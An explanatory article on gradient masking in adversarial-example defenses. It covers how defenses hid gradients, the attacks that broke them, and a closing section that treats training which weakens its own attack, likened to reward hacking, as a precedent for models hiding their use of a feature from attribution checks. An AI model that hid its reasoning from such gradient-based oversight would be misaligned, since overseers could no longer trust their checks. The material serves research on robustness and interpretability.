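# Gradient Masking in Adversarial Defenses as a Precedent for Models That Hide Feature Use

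## What an input gradient measures and what it can miss

Gradient masking occurs when a machine learning model's gradients are of little use for finding inputs that fool it, even though such inputs exist. The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that a model misclassifies after someone has changed them so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Around 2018, researchers found that many published defenses against adversarial examples had done little more than mask gradients. The defended models had looked robust because the standard attacks follow gradients. Masking that results from a defense's design is usually called obfuscated gradients.

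Researchers also use gradients to explain predictions, and a similar failure is possible there. Suppose a hospital trains a network to recognize pneumonia on X-rays and does not want it to rely on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the film. The hospital could use attribution regularization, which adds a penalty during training whenever the gradient on the marker's pixels is large. The gradient shrinks, but the network may still use the marker. Whether gradient masking is a good precedent for this problem depends on what a gradient measures and what it misses.

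### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. The input is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), its features: the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, say, or the columns of a patient's record. A neural network first computes one unbounded number for each class, the logit or class score S(c), and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and serve as probabilities:

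P(c) = exp S(c) / Σₖ exp S(k)

Training also needs a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on an example whose correct class is y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, L = −log P(y), which is near zero when the correct class has a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the average loss.

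Training a neural network uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. To compute an input gradient, the weights are held fixed and the derivative of an output (a logit, a probability or the loss) is taken with respect to each feature of one particular input. A single backward pass computes all of these derivatives, about 150,000 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. This efficiency explains much of the gradient's popularity. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the obvious alternative, altering the features one after another and running the network each time, can take hours for a single image.

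The input gradient depends on which output one differentiates. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, where each class's weight is its predicted probability, with one subtracted for the correct class. If the network is right and almost certain, all these weights are close to zero, so the loss gradient nearly vanishes even if the logits' gradients are large.

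For a linear model the gradient contains everything there is to know. If S(x) = w·x + b, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is the weight wᵢ, at every input and for changes of any size. A deep network is not linear, but near a given input one can approximate it by a linear function, and this is how Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified reading the gradient as a ranking of pixels:

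S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + ∇ₓS(x)·δ

The approximation is good for a sufficiently small change δ. Nothing in the gradient itself tells us how small that is.

People who worry about a marker on an X-ray want to know whether the diagnosis would differ if the marker were absent, not how it would respond to an infinitesimal change. Here, a model depends on a feature if changing the feature by a realistic amount changes the output. The change in output as a feature moves from a to b equals the integral of the output's derivative with respect to that feature from a to b. The gradient at b gives only one value of that derivative. This value is close to the average if the derivative is nearly constant between a and b, but otherwise it may be very far from it.

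Even in a linear model, ranking features by gradient can give a different order from ranking them by their contribution to the output. Ancona and colleagues take a forecast of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. By the gradient, the second investment matters almost ten times as much as the first. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 of the final capital and the second for 10,000. They call the gradient ranking local and the contribution ranking global.

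### Gradients for finding adversarial examples

An attacker wants to raise the loss while changing the input as little as possible, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to push each feature. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why tiny pushes suffice. Take a linear score with n weights of average size m, and move every feature by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign. No feature has moved by more than ε, yet the score has moved by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of features. An image has a great many. Applied to a network's loss, this gives the fast gradient sign method:

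x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In their demonstration on photographs, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the classification. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

The method takes one step, and its aim is speed; *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) cautions that it does not look for the smallest change that would work. Projected gradient descent is the more thorough version. It starts from the input, or from a random point near it, takes a small step of size α, pulls back any feature that has strayed further than ε from its original value, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats:

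x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(x(t), y)) ]

Here Π stands for the projection, or pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This conjecture only compares gradient-based attacks with one another, so it gives no assurance about a model whose gradients are bad, a limit that became important later.

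Both attacks keep only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative of one millionth produces the same step as a derivative of ten. A small gradient therefore does not by itself stop them, but a derivative that is exactly zero or has the wrong sign does.

### Gradients for explaining predictions

An attribution gives each feature a score intended to measure how much that feature mattered to one prediction. Four attribution methods recur in this literature, all built from the input gradient. Below, f is the output to explain, usually a logit or a probability.

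The plain gradient, often shown as a heatmap under the name saliency map, uses the derivative itself or its absolute value:

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". That is a fair first approximation, but a pixel with a small gradient can still play a part in the network's output.

Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value:

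xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient multiplied by the input is exactly the feature's contribution to the score, as with the two investments. But this product is zero whenever the input is zero, even if the model relies on that input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

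Their own method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input, where each zⱼ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise:

(1/n) · Σⱼ ∂f(x + zⱼ)/∂xᵢ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and that averaging gradients over more than about 50 noisy copies of an image brought little further gain. Both findings rest on visual judgment because there was no ground truth to compare the maps with.

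Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, goes further afield. One chooses a baseline x̄, such as an all-black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called completeness. So if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's score is the whole difference in output, whatever the gradient at the input is. The method needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, compared with one for the plain gradient, and its result depends on the choice of baseline.

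### A worked case of saturation

Take a model with a single feature s, which runs from −1 to 1, and let the probability of one class be

f(s) = sigmoid(20s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20s))

Suppose a model uses only one feature, s, and its output f is the softmax probability of the first of two classes with logits 20s and 0. At s = 1, f is 0.999999998 and its slope, 20 · f · (1 − f), is about 4 in 100 million. Changing s to −1 drops f to 0.000000002. The model depends entirely on s, yet the gradient at s = 1 is almost zero because the function is saturated, meaning it has reached a flat part of its curve. The slope is above 1 only where s is within about 0.14 of zero, so if s is always close to 1 or −1 in the training data, the gradient is negligible at every training point.

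The four methods give very different scores to s at s = 1:

| Method | Score for s |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00000004 |
| Gradient times input | 0.00000004 |
| SmoothGrad, noise at 10% of the range | about 0.0001 |
| SmoothGrad, noise at 20% of the range | about 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline s = 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline s = −1 | almost 1 |

SmoothGrad detects the dependence only to the extent that its noise reaches the steep part of the curve. The path used by integrated gradients crosses all or half of the steep part by construction.

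Rounding makes the problem slightly worse. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, sigmoid(20) rounds to exactly 1, so a program that computes the slope as 20 · f · (1 − f) returns zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a gradient attack started at s = 1 would not move.

In this toy model, differentiating the logit instead of the probability would reveal the dependence, because the logit 20s has a slope of 20 everywhere. In real networks, the logits can flatten too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) reports a test in which thirty random photographs were each varied in brightness from black to full and fed to a 22-layer image classifier. For most of the photographs, the probability of the top class had already flattened at a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the outputs of the intermediate layers also flattened. In one photograph of a camera, which the network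 classified correctly with a score of 0.9938, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966. This is one image and an old network, but it shows that the opposite error also occurs, with large gradients on pixels that the prediction did not need.

Functions other than the sigmoid also saturate. In their 2017 paper, the same three researchers use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the most common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, and at x = 2 the gradient is exactly zero. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for language models, where the features are the numbers that encode each word of a text. They add that integrated gradients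 can also understate a feature's influence where the output changes abruptly. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) also raise saturation as an objection to penalizing gradients during training.

### Three ways a gradient can mislead

In the case just worked through, the gradient is flat. It is near zero at the input, but a larger change to the input would alter the output a great deal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as a property of the function's local shape that can affect any method that uses only the immediate neighborhood of the input.

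The gradient can also change so quickly, whether or not it is small, that its value at one point is a poor guide to its value a short distance away. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a trace of noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The picture looked the same to a human and the network classified it correctly throughout, yet the pixel's derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. Someone can exploit this. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly so that its heatmap became that of a cat, while the network's output barely changed.

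Finally, heatmaps and rankings show gradients relative to one another, so much larger gradients on other features can obscure a feature that matters, even if its own derivative hasn't changed. For example, suppose f = x₁ + 0.001 · sin(1,000,000 · x₂). The second feature can never shift the output by more than 0.002, but its derivative reaches 1,000, while that of x₁ is always 1. On a heatmap scaled to its brightest point, x₁ is nearly black, although moving it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Milder forms of this problem occur in practice. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels with extreme gradients can leave a map almost entirely black unless those gradients are capped. The fast gradient sign method would not miss x₁ here, because it uses only the sign of each derivative, not its size.

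## How adversarial defenses hid their gradients

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced the term gradient masking in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They noticed that a model with masked gradients is often still vulnerable to adversarial examples computed for a smoother version of it. An attacker can therefore train a substitute network to imitate the defended one, use the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples, and submit them to the original. Many succeed, because adversarial examples for one model often fool another.

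The substitute attack still fooled a model made robust to changes of ε = 0.15, at rates of up to 71.25%, but it stopped working when the researchers made the model robust to changes of ε = 0.3. They concluded that robustness to larger, finite changes is real protection, while robustness to small and infinitesimal changes is a case of gradient masking. A penalty on the input gradient constrains only the response to infinitesimal changes, so by this standard attribution regularization offers weaker assurance.

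### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used two networks of the same size instead, and a softmax with a temperature T:

P(c) = exp(S(c)/T) / Σₖ exp(S(k)/T)

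A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains the first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains the second network at the same temperature to reproduce these probabilities, and sets the temperature back to 1 when deploying it.

The stated purpose of distillation was to shrink the gradients that attackers exploit, and it did. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 for a network without distillation. The success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount fell from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on unaltered images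 barely fell.

Papernot and colleagues took the tiny gradients as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to its input. Differentiating the softmax above produces a factor of 1/T, so for given logits a higher temperature means smaller derivatives. The temperature returns to 1 after training but the weights stay the same, so they expected the low sensitivity to persist. They called this an intuition that needed further analysis. Oddly, in the same paper they dismissed an older method that penalizes gradients directly, arguing that limiting the response to infinitesimal changes constrains a model only very near its training examples.

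This holds only for given logits, and training at a high temperature changes the logits. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network trained at temperature 100 learns logits about 100 times larger to make up for the division. The absolute values of the logits for each image added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Suppose one class's logit leads another's by 150. During training, the division reduces this lead to 1.5, which in a two-class problem gives the leading class a probability of about 82%. At temperature 1 the lead stays at 150, and the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁶⁵. The 32-bit numbers used in most neural networks cannot represent anything smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the probability and the gradient both round to zero, and the softmax saturates as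 sigmoid(20s) did in the earlier example.

The remedy is to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. Dividing every logit by the same number keeps their order, so the predicted class doesn't change. With this and two smaller adjustments to the pixel-changing attack, Carlini and Wagner turned 96.4% of digits into a wrong class of their choice by altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and had to alter more pixels. Because they had tuned the attack for the distilled network, the comparison exaggerates its relative success there, but the results show no sign that distillation protected the network.

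Using the gradients of the logits would also have avoided the saturated softmax, but that was not enough for this attack, which gave every change in a logit the same weight. Raising a logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability near zero, whereas lowering the top logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. Distillation magnified the irrelevant differences along with the rest. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the same two researchers designed attacks with a better objective and found adversarial examples for every image they tried, whether they limited the number of changed pixels, the overall distance or the largest change to any pixel.

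Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stops the fast gradient sign method. Dividing the logits by T did not make that attack work again, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. But adversarial examples existed for every image in their tests, so the failure shows a weakness in the one-step attack.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

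By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with iterative attacks such as projected gradient descent, and many defenses passed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained why many of these results were wrong in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They coined the term "obfuscated gradients" to distinguish masking by design from masking that a model learns during training. They assumed a white-box attacker, who knows the network, its weights and the defense, but cannot predict any random numbers the defense draws.

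"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" calls a gradient shattered when it does not exist or is incorrect. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually flips none of these digits, so the derivative is zero. At a threshold, where a digit flips, the derivative does not exist. The classifier still depends on brightness, because a larger change flips several digits.

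To attack such a defense, Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real defended model forward to get its true output, but on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that resembles it. For thermometer encoding they replaced each jump with a ramp. Many other defenses use a step g that cleans up the image and returns something close to the original, so that g(x) ≈ x. There the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

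∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the cleaned image g(x)

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but an attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and they only need to raise the loss on average. The attack still needs the true forward pass. When the researchers used the smooth replacement in both directions, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely, because it was optimizing against a different model.

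A classifier with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' own attack at ε = 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels. The new attack reduced that to 0%. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. This is probably because the designers had trained the model only against their own weak attack.

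Randomized defenses produce stochastic gradients. One of them enlarges each photograph to a randomly chosen size and adds a random border of black pixels before classifying it. An attacker who computes a gradient gets the right answer for one draw of the random numbers, but the next draw moves the picture. Expectation over transformation solves this by attacking the average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, which one can estimate from k samples:

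∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x))

Averaging the gradients from many random draws tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one draw, leaving a direction that works for most of them. SmoothGrad uses the same calculation to explain a prediction, with added noise as the transformation. The designers of the resizing defense had tried to attack it with a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, which left 32.8% accuracy, and had called an attack on a larger set "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws. Averaging ten gradients at each step was enough to defeat another defense, which switches off neurons at random.

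Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defenses that repeat a computation many times. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the repetitions. Over 200 repetitions, a factor of 0.9 from each gives a product of less than a billionth, and a factor of 1.1 gives about 190 million. Defense-GAN is one such defense. It uses a generator G, a network that has learned to turn a list of random numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. Given an image, the defense searches by gradient descent for the z whose digit G(z) is closest to the image, then classifies G(z) instead. The generator is meant to draw only normal digits, so any adversarial change should disappear. To compute the defense's gradient, an attacker would have to differentiate through the entire search.

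With reparameterization, the attacker varies z and considers only images that the generator can produce, x = G(z). A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can skip the search and differentiate through the generator just once. Athalye and colleagues found such adversarial examples for every digit they tried, with about one and a half times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier. The generator can therefore produce adversarial examples, which contradicts the principle behind the defense.

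This attack failed against the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different image, which is often enough to spoil the adversarial example. The researchers then used backward pass differentiable approximation and succeeded on 45% of images. The evidence for reparameterization is therefore weaker than for the other two techniques, because it defeated only an idealized version of the defense.

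### The nine defenses of 2018

Athalye and colleagues used these attacks in a case study of all nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers circumvented six of those completely and one partially, while staying within the limits each defense's designers had set on how much an attack could change an input. ImageNet, in the table below, is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

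| Defense | Gradient problem | Data | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
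| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The figures describe each defense by itself, without the adversarial training that some designers added. The rows are not a ranking, since MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10 and the permitted changes differ in size. Cascade adversarial training, for example, faced changes half as large as those that left Mądry's model with 47% accuracy. The detector's entry is a little unfair, because its designers offered it as a way to study adversarial examples and told the researchers that they did not intend it as a defense.

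The Mądry defense kept 47% because it does not interfere with the attacker's gradient. At each training step, it runs projected gradient descent to find the most damaging change within the limit ε, and then adjusts the weights θ to classify the damaged image correctly:

minimize over θ: E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The bracketed quantity is the loss after a finite change of up to ε, whereas a gradient penalty measures only the slope at the starting point. A flat spot around each training image does not lower the bracketed quantity if the loss rises further out, provided the attack used in training can reach that higher loss. Training with a one-step attack can fail because the attack may not reach it.

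Athalye and colleagues had two reasons to believe that this model's gradients were sound. Their attacks worked on it some of the time, and Mądry and colleagues had already run all the checks for masking that the 2018 study recommends. Neither reason proves that the gradients were sound, and a classifier that fails on more than half of slightly altered photographs is not secure. But Athalye and colleagues found no grounds, using their new techniques, to lower the accuracy that the model's designers had claimed.

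### Masking after 2018

The attack techniques have been public since 2018, but researchers still publish defenses that they break. "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense from 2024, feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from several of its layers using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts the largest scores, then keeps the third-highest resulting score for each class. At any given input, the output responds only to the selected scores, so the gradient contains no information about the others.

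In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first ran AutoAttack, a widely used off-the-shelf attack, which left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then replaced the defense's CrossMax step with a plain average, computed adversarial examples on this altered model and tested them on the real one. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%.

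This defense had seemed convincing because of how its gradients looked. Starting from a blank image and following the gradient toward "cat" produces cat-like shapes. Robust models often have interpretable gradients like these, and the defense's designers had cited them as evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues found that the gradients were interpretable but the model had little robustness. This matters for people who judge a model by its heatmaps, because a sensible-looking gradient does not guarantee that the model behaves sensibly a short distance away. The attackers' first version had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. One of the defense's designers found it, and the figures above are the corrected ones.

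Gradient masking can occur without a defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. For one image, a network gave the logits 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "not marked". The second probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which the computer recorded as zero, and the first is exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient weights each logit's gradient by the predicted probability minus the label. Here the weights are (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0), so the whole input gradient is zero. A similar image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 still had a usable gradient.

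Mahmood and colleagues tested 1,000 bubbles on a 20-layer network trained only on clearly filled and clearly empty ones, and all 1,000 had a zero gradient at the first step of the attack. They also tested a version of the network whose training data included ambiguous marks. An attack using the cross-entropy loss left this version with 16.8% accuracy when it could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, but 64.4% when it could change every pixel completely. A working attack cannot do worse when it is allowed larger changes, so this attack was failing. When they instead used the difference between the two logits as the loss, which bypasses the softmax, accuracy dropped to 0% at every size of change they tried.

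The network trained only on clear bubbles, however, withstood changes of up to 8 brightness levels under either loss. Attacks using the logit difference reduced its accuracy to 0% only when they could alter pixels without limit. Its zero gradients had concealed a real dependence on the pixels, but not a vulnerability to changes too small to notice. Mahmood and colleagues believe that they were the first to observe gradient masking in classifiers without any defense. This is the closest parallel to attribution so far, because nobody had set out to flatten these gradients, which resulted from ordinary training on an easy task.

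Suspicions of masking are sometimes mostly unfounded. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) studied defenses meant to remove adversarial changes by compressing and restoring an image before classifying it. One of the compression models, Hyperprior, is designed to stay close to the original image. Another, CRDR, has a setting that fills in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet after ten steps of projected gradient descent, with changes of up to 8/255.

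| Gradient used by the attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| True gradient of the whole system | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| Gradient of the classifier, ignoring compression | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| Compression's derivative replaced with 1 | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| Compression's derivative taken from a trained imitation | 0.02% | 26.64% |

Hyperprior's true gradient was useless. In a longer test, random numbers worked about as well. Every substitute gradient worked far better, and the best one eliminated the apparent robustness. With CRDR, the true gradient worked better than any of these substitutes, as expected if nothing were masking it. Using gradients from CRDR at a different realism setting lowered the accuracy slightly further, to 21.18%.

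Longer attacks weaken Räber and colleagues' conclusion that realism itself provides robustness. On 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 24.36% after ten steps to 6.46% after 400. Realism did help somewhat, since the low-realism setting ended at 1.52%. But most of CRDR's apparent robustness seems to come from making the attacker compute longer, which Athalye and colleagues had already argued does not make a defense more robust. A usable gradient rules out gradient masking as the explanation for a good result, but it doesn't establish how robust the defense is.

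The problem turned up in privacy research in October 2026. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face recognition network tries to recover the faces of people in its training data. The attacker uses the network's gradients to steer an image generator toward a face that the network classifies as the target person. Several defenses interfere with those gradients. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the same networks and generator and changed only the attack's loss and step size, increasing the step size tenfold.

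One of their losses is a modified cross-entropy with a target value slightly above 1. The derivative of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability. The modified loss uses a target value of about 1.05, so its derivative is about p − 1.05. The magnitude of this derivative never falls below about 0.05, so the attack can keep improving the face after the network is certain.

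To measure leakage, the researchers counted how often a separate classifier recognized the right person in the recovered face. On FaceScrub, a standard set of celebrity photographs, the new attacks raised this rate from 10.5% to 69.2% for a defense named NegLS and from 40.1% to 87.3% for another, Trap-MID. The standard attack had reached 82.3% on an undefended network, so Trap-MID's protection had depended heavily on the attack used to measure it. Plotted as heatmaps, the gradients of NegLS traced the target's eyes, nose and mouth even while the standard attack was failing to recover most of the faces.

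The undefended network's rate also rose, to 96.9%, so part of the increase reflects a weak standard attack rather than masking by the defenses. NegLS still gave some protection compared with that figure, and on a second set of faces its leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues also included, as a research instrument, a network that deliberately sacrifices robustness. It leaked 5.8% on FaceScrub under the old attack and no more under the new ones.

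## How a model in training can weaken the attack it trains on

Thermometer encoding and random resizing are built-in components that mask gradients. Masking can also develop during adversarial training, even though this training adds no such component and is meant to make the network robust. The training attack gets its direction from the network's own gradient, and every weight update changes that gradient along with the predictions.

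### Two ways to lower the training loss

The min-max problem behind Mądry and colleagues' defense has an inner maximization over the change δ and an outer minimization over the weights θ. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack has to approximate it. Projected gradient descent with ten steps needs ten gradient computations for every update, and the fast gradient sign method needs only one. With the one-step attack, the problem becomes

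minimize over θ: E[ L(x + δ₁(θ), y; θ) ], where δ₁(θ) = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y; θ))

The weights now appear twice, once in the loss and once in the attack. Because δ₁ is one of the permitted changes, the loss it causes cannot exceed the worst loss within the limit:

L(x + δ₁(θ), y; θ) ≤ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ)

Training lowers the left side. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a sufficiently flexible network can bring it close to zero in two ways. In a robust network, the right side is also close to zero, so no permitted change does much harm. In the other solution, which they call a degenerate minimum, the right side stays large but the attack fails to find the harmful change.

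The second solution can require very little. Take a single feature, let ε be 1, and suppose that the loss after a change δ is

L(δ) = 0.1 · exp(4δ) − 0.001 · sin(1000δ)

Without the sine term, the slope at δ = 0 is 0.4, so the attack moves to δ = 1 and causes a loss of 5.46. The sine term changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it changes the slope at zero to −0.6. The attack then moves to δ = −1, where the loss is about 0.003. The training loss falls by a factor of about 2,000, but a change of δ = 1 is as harmful as before. The slope at zero is also steeper, so a check for vanishing gradients would not detect the problem.

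Training may not reach such a solution, even though one exists. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it is defined, so each weight update is computed with δ₁ held fixed, and no single update is directed at weakening the attack.

### Measurements on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet with a one-step attack that follows the gradient toward the class with the lowest score and can change each pixel by up to 16 of 256 brightness levels. The network resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step adversarial examples made on one network seldom fool another, so the researchers expected their network to be safe from attackers who could not see its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues later compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3.

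| Measurement | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One-step loss as a share of multi-step loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step changes | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Mean gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error on unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Error, one-step attack using its own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error, one-step attack computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
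| Error, random step followed by a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Error, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The first row is the approximation ratio, which measures how close the one-step attack comes to solving the inner maximization. "Ensemble Adversarial Training" says the attack gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but it treats a drop to 7% as a deterioration, so the figures must be shares of that loss. The true maximum is unknown and may be higher than the multi-step attack's result, so the true ratios may be lower still. Even for the ordinary network, 19% is low. The cosine similarity fell almost to zero, so the one-step attack was pushing in a direction nearly unrelated to that of a better attack.

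The gradient norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flat around the images the way it does in defensive distillation. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images, they found sharp curvature very close to the image, so the slope there was a poor guide to the loss a little further out.

An attacker with full access to the adversarially trained network caused 26.6% error using that network's gradient, while an attacker using a different network's gradient caused 36.3%. Adversarial examples computed on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks. They caused 31.1% error on an undefended Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3. This drop shows that the attack itself had become weaker, because if training had only made the network resistant to one kind of change, those changes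 should still have fooled Inception v4 as often as before.

The random-step attack in the table uses half the permitted change to move randomly away from the image before computing a gradient. On one of the two adversarially trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested, this worked better than two gradient steps, and they concluded that this network's local gradients were worse than random directions. On the other, an Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps caused more error (41.6%) than the random-step attack (37.5%).

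### Reward hacking and the general condition

Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, an AI safety term for scoring well on a formal objective through behavior the designer didn't intend. The formal objective here is a low loss under attack, and a network can achieve it by weakening the attack. The comparison is about the outcome, so it holds even if an image classifier has no goals and doesn't plan.

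"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" attributes the degenerate minimum to the weights' influence on both the minimization and the maximization. More generally, training can improve a measurement without improving the quantity it is supposed to track when the trained parameters affect both that quantity and how the measurement is made. Attribution regularization meets this condition because the weights determine the input gradient that the penalty measures. The pressure to distort the measurement is also more direct than in one-step adversarial training, because each weight update uses the gradient of the penalty itself.

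One remedy, used in ensemble adversarial training, is to generate some of the adversarial examples with other networks whose weights stay fixed. A perturbation δ from a fixed network does not depend on θ, so changing θ cannot make δ weaker. To reach a low loss L(x + δ, y; θ), the model in training has to classify the altered image correctly. These perturbations are still reasonably harmful, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

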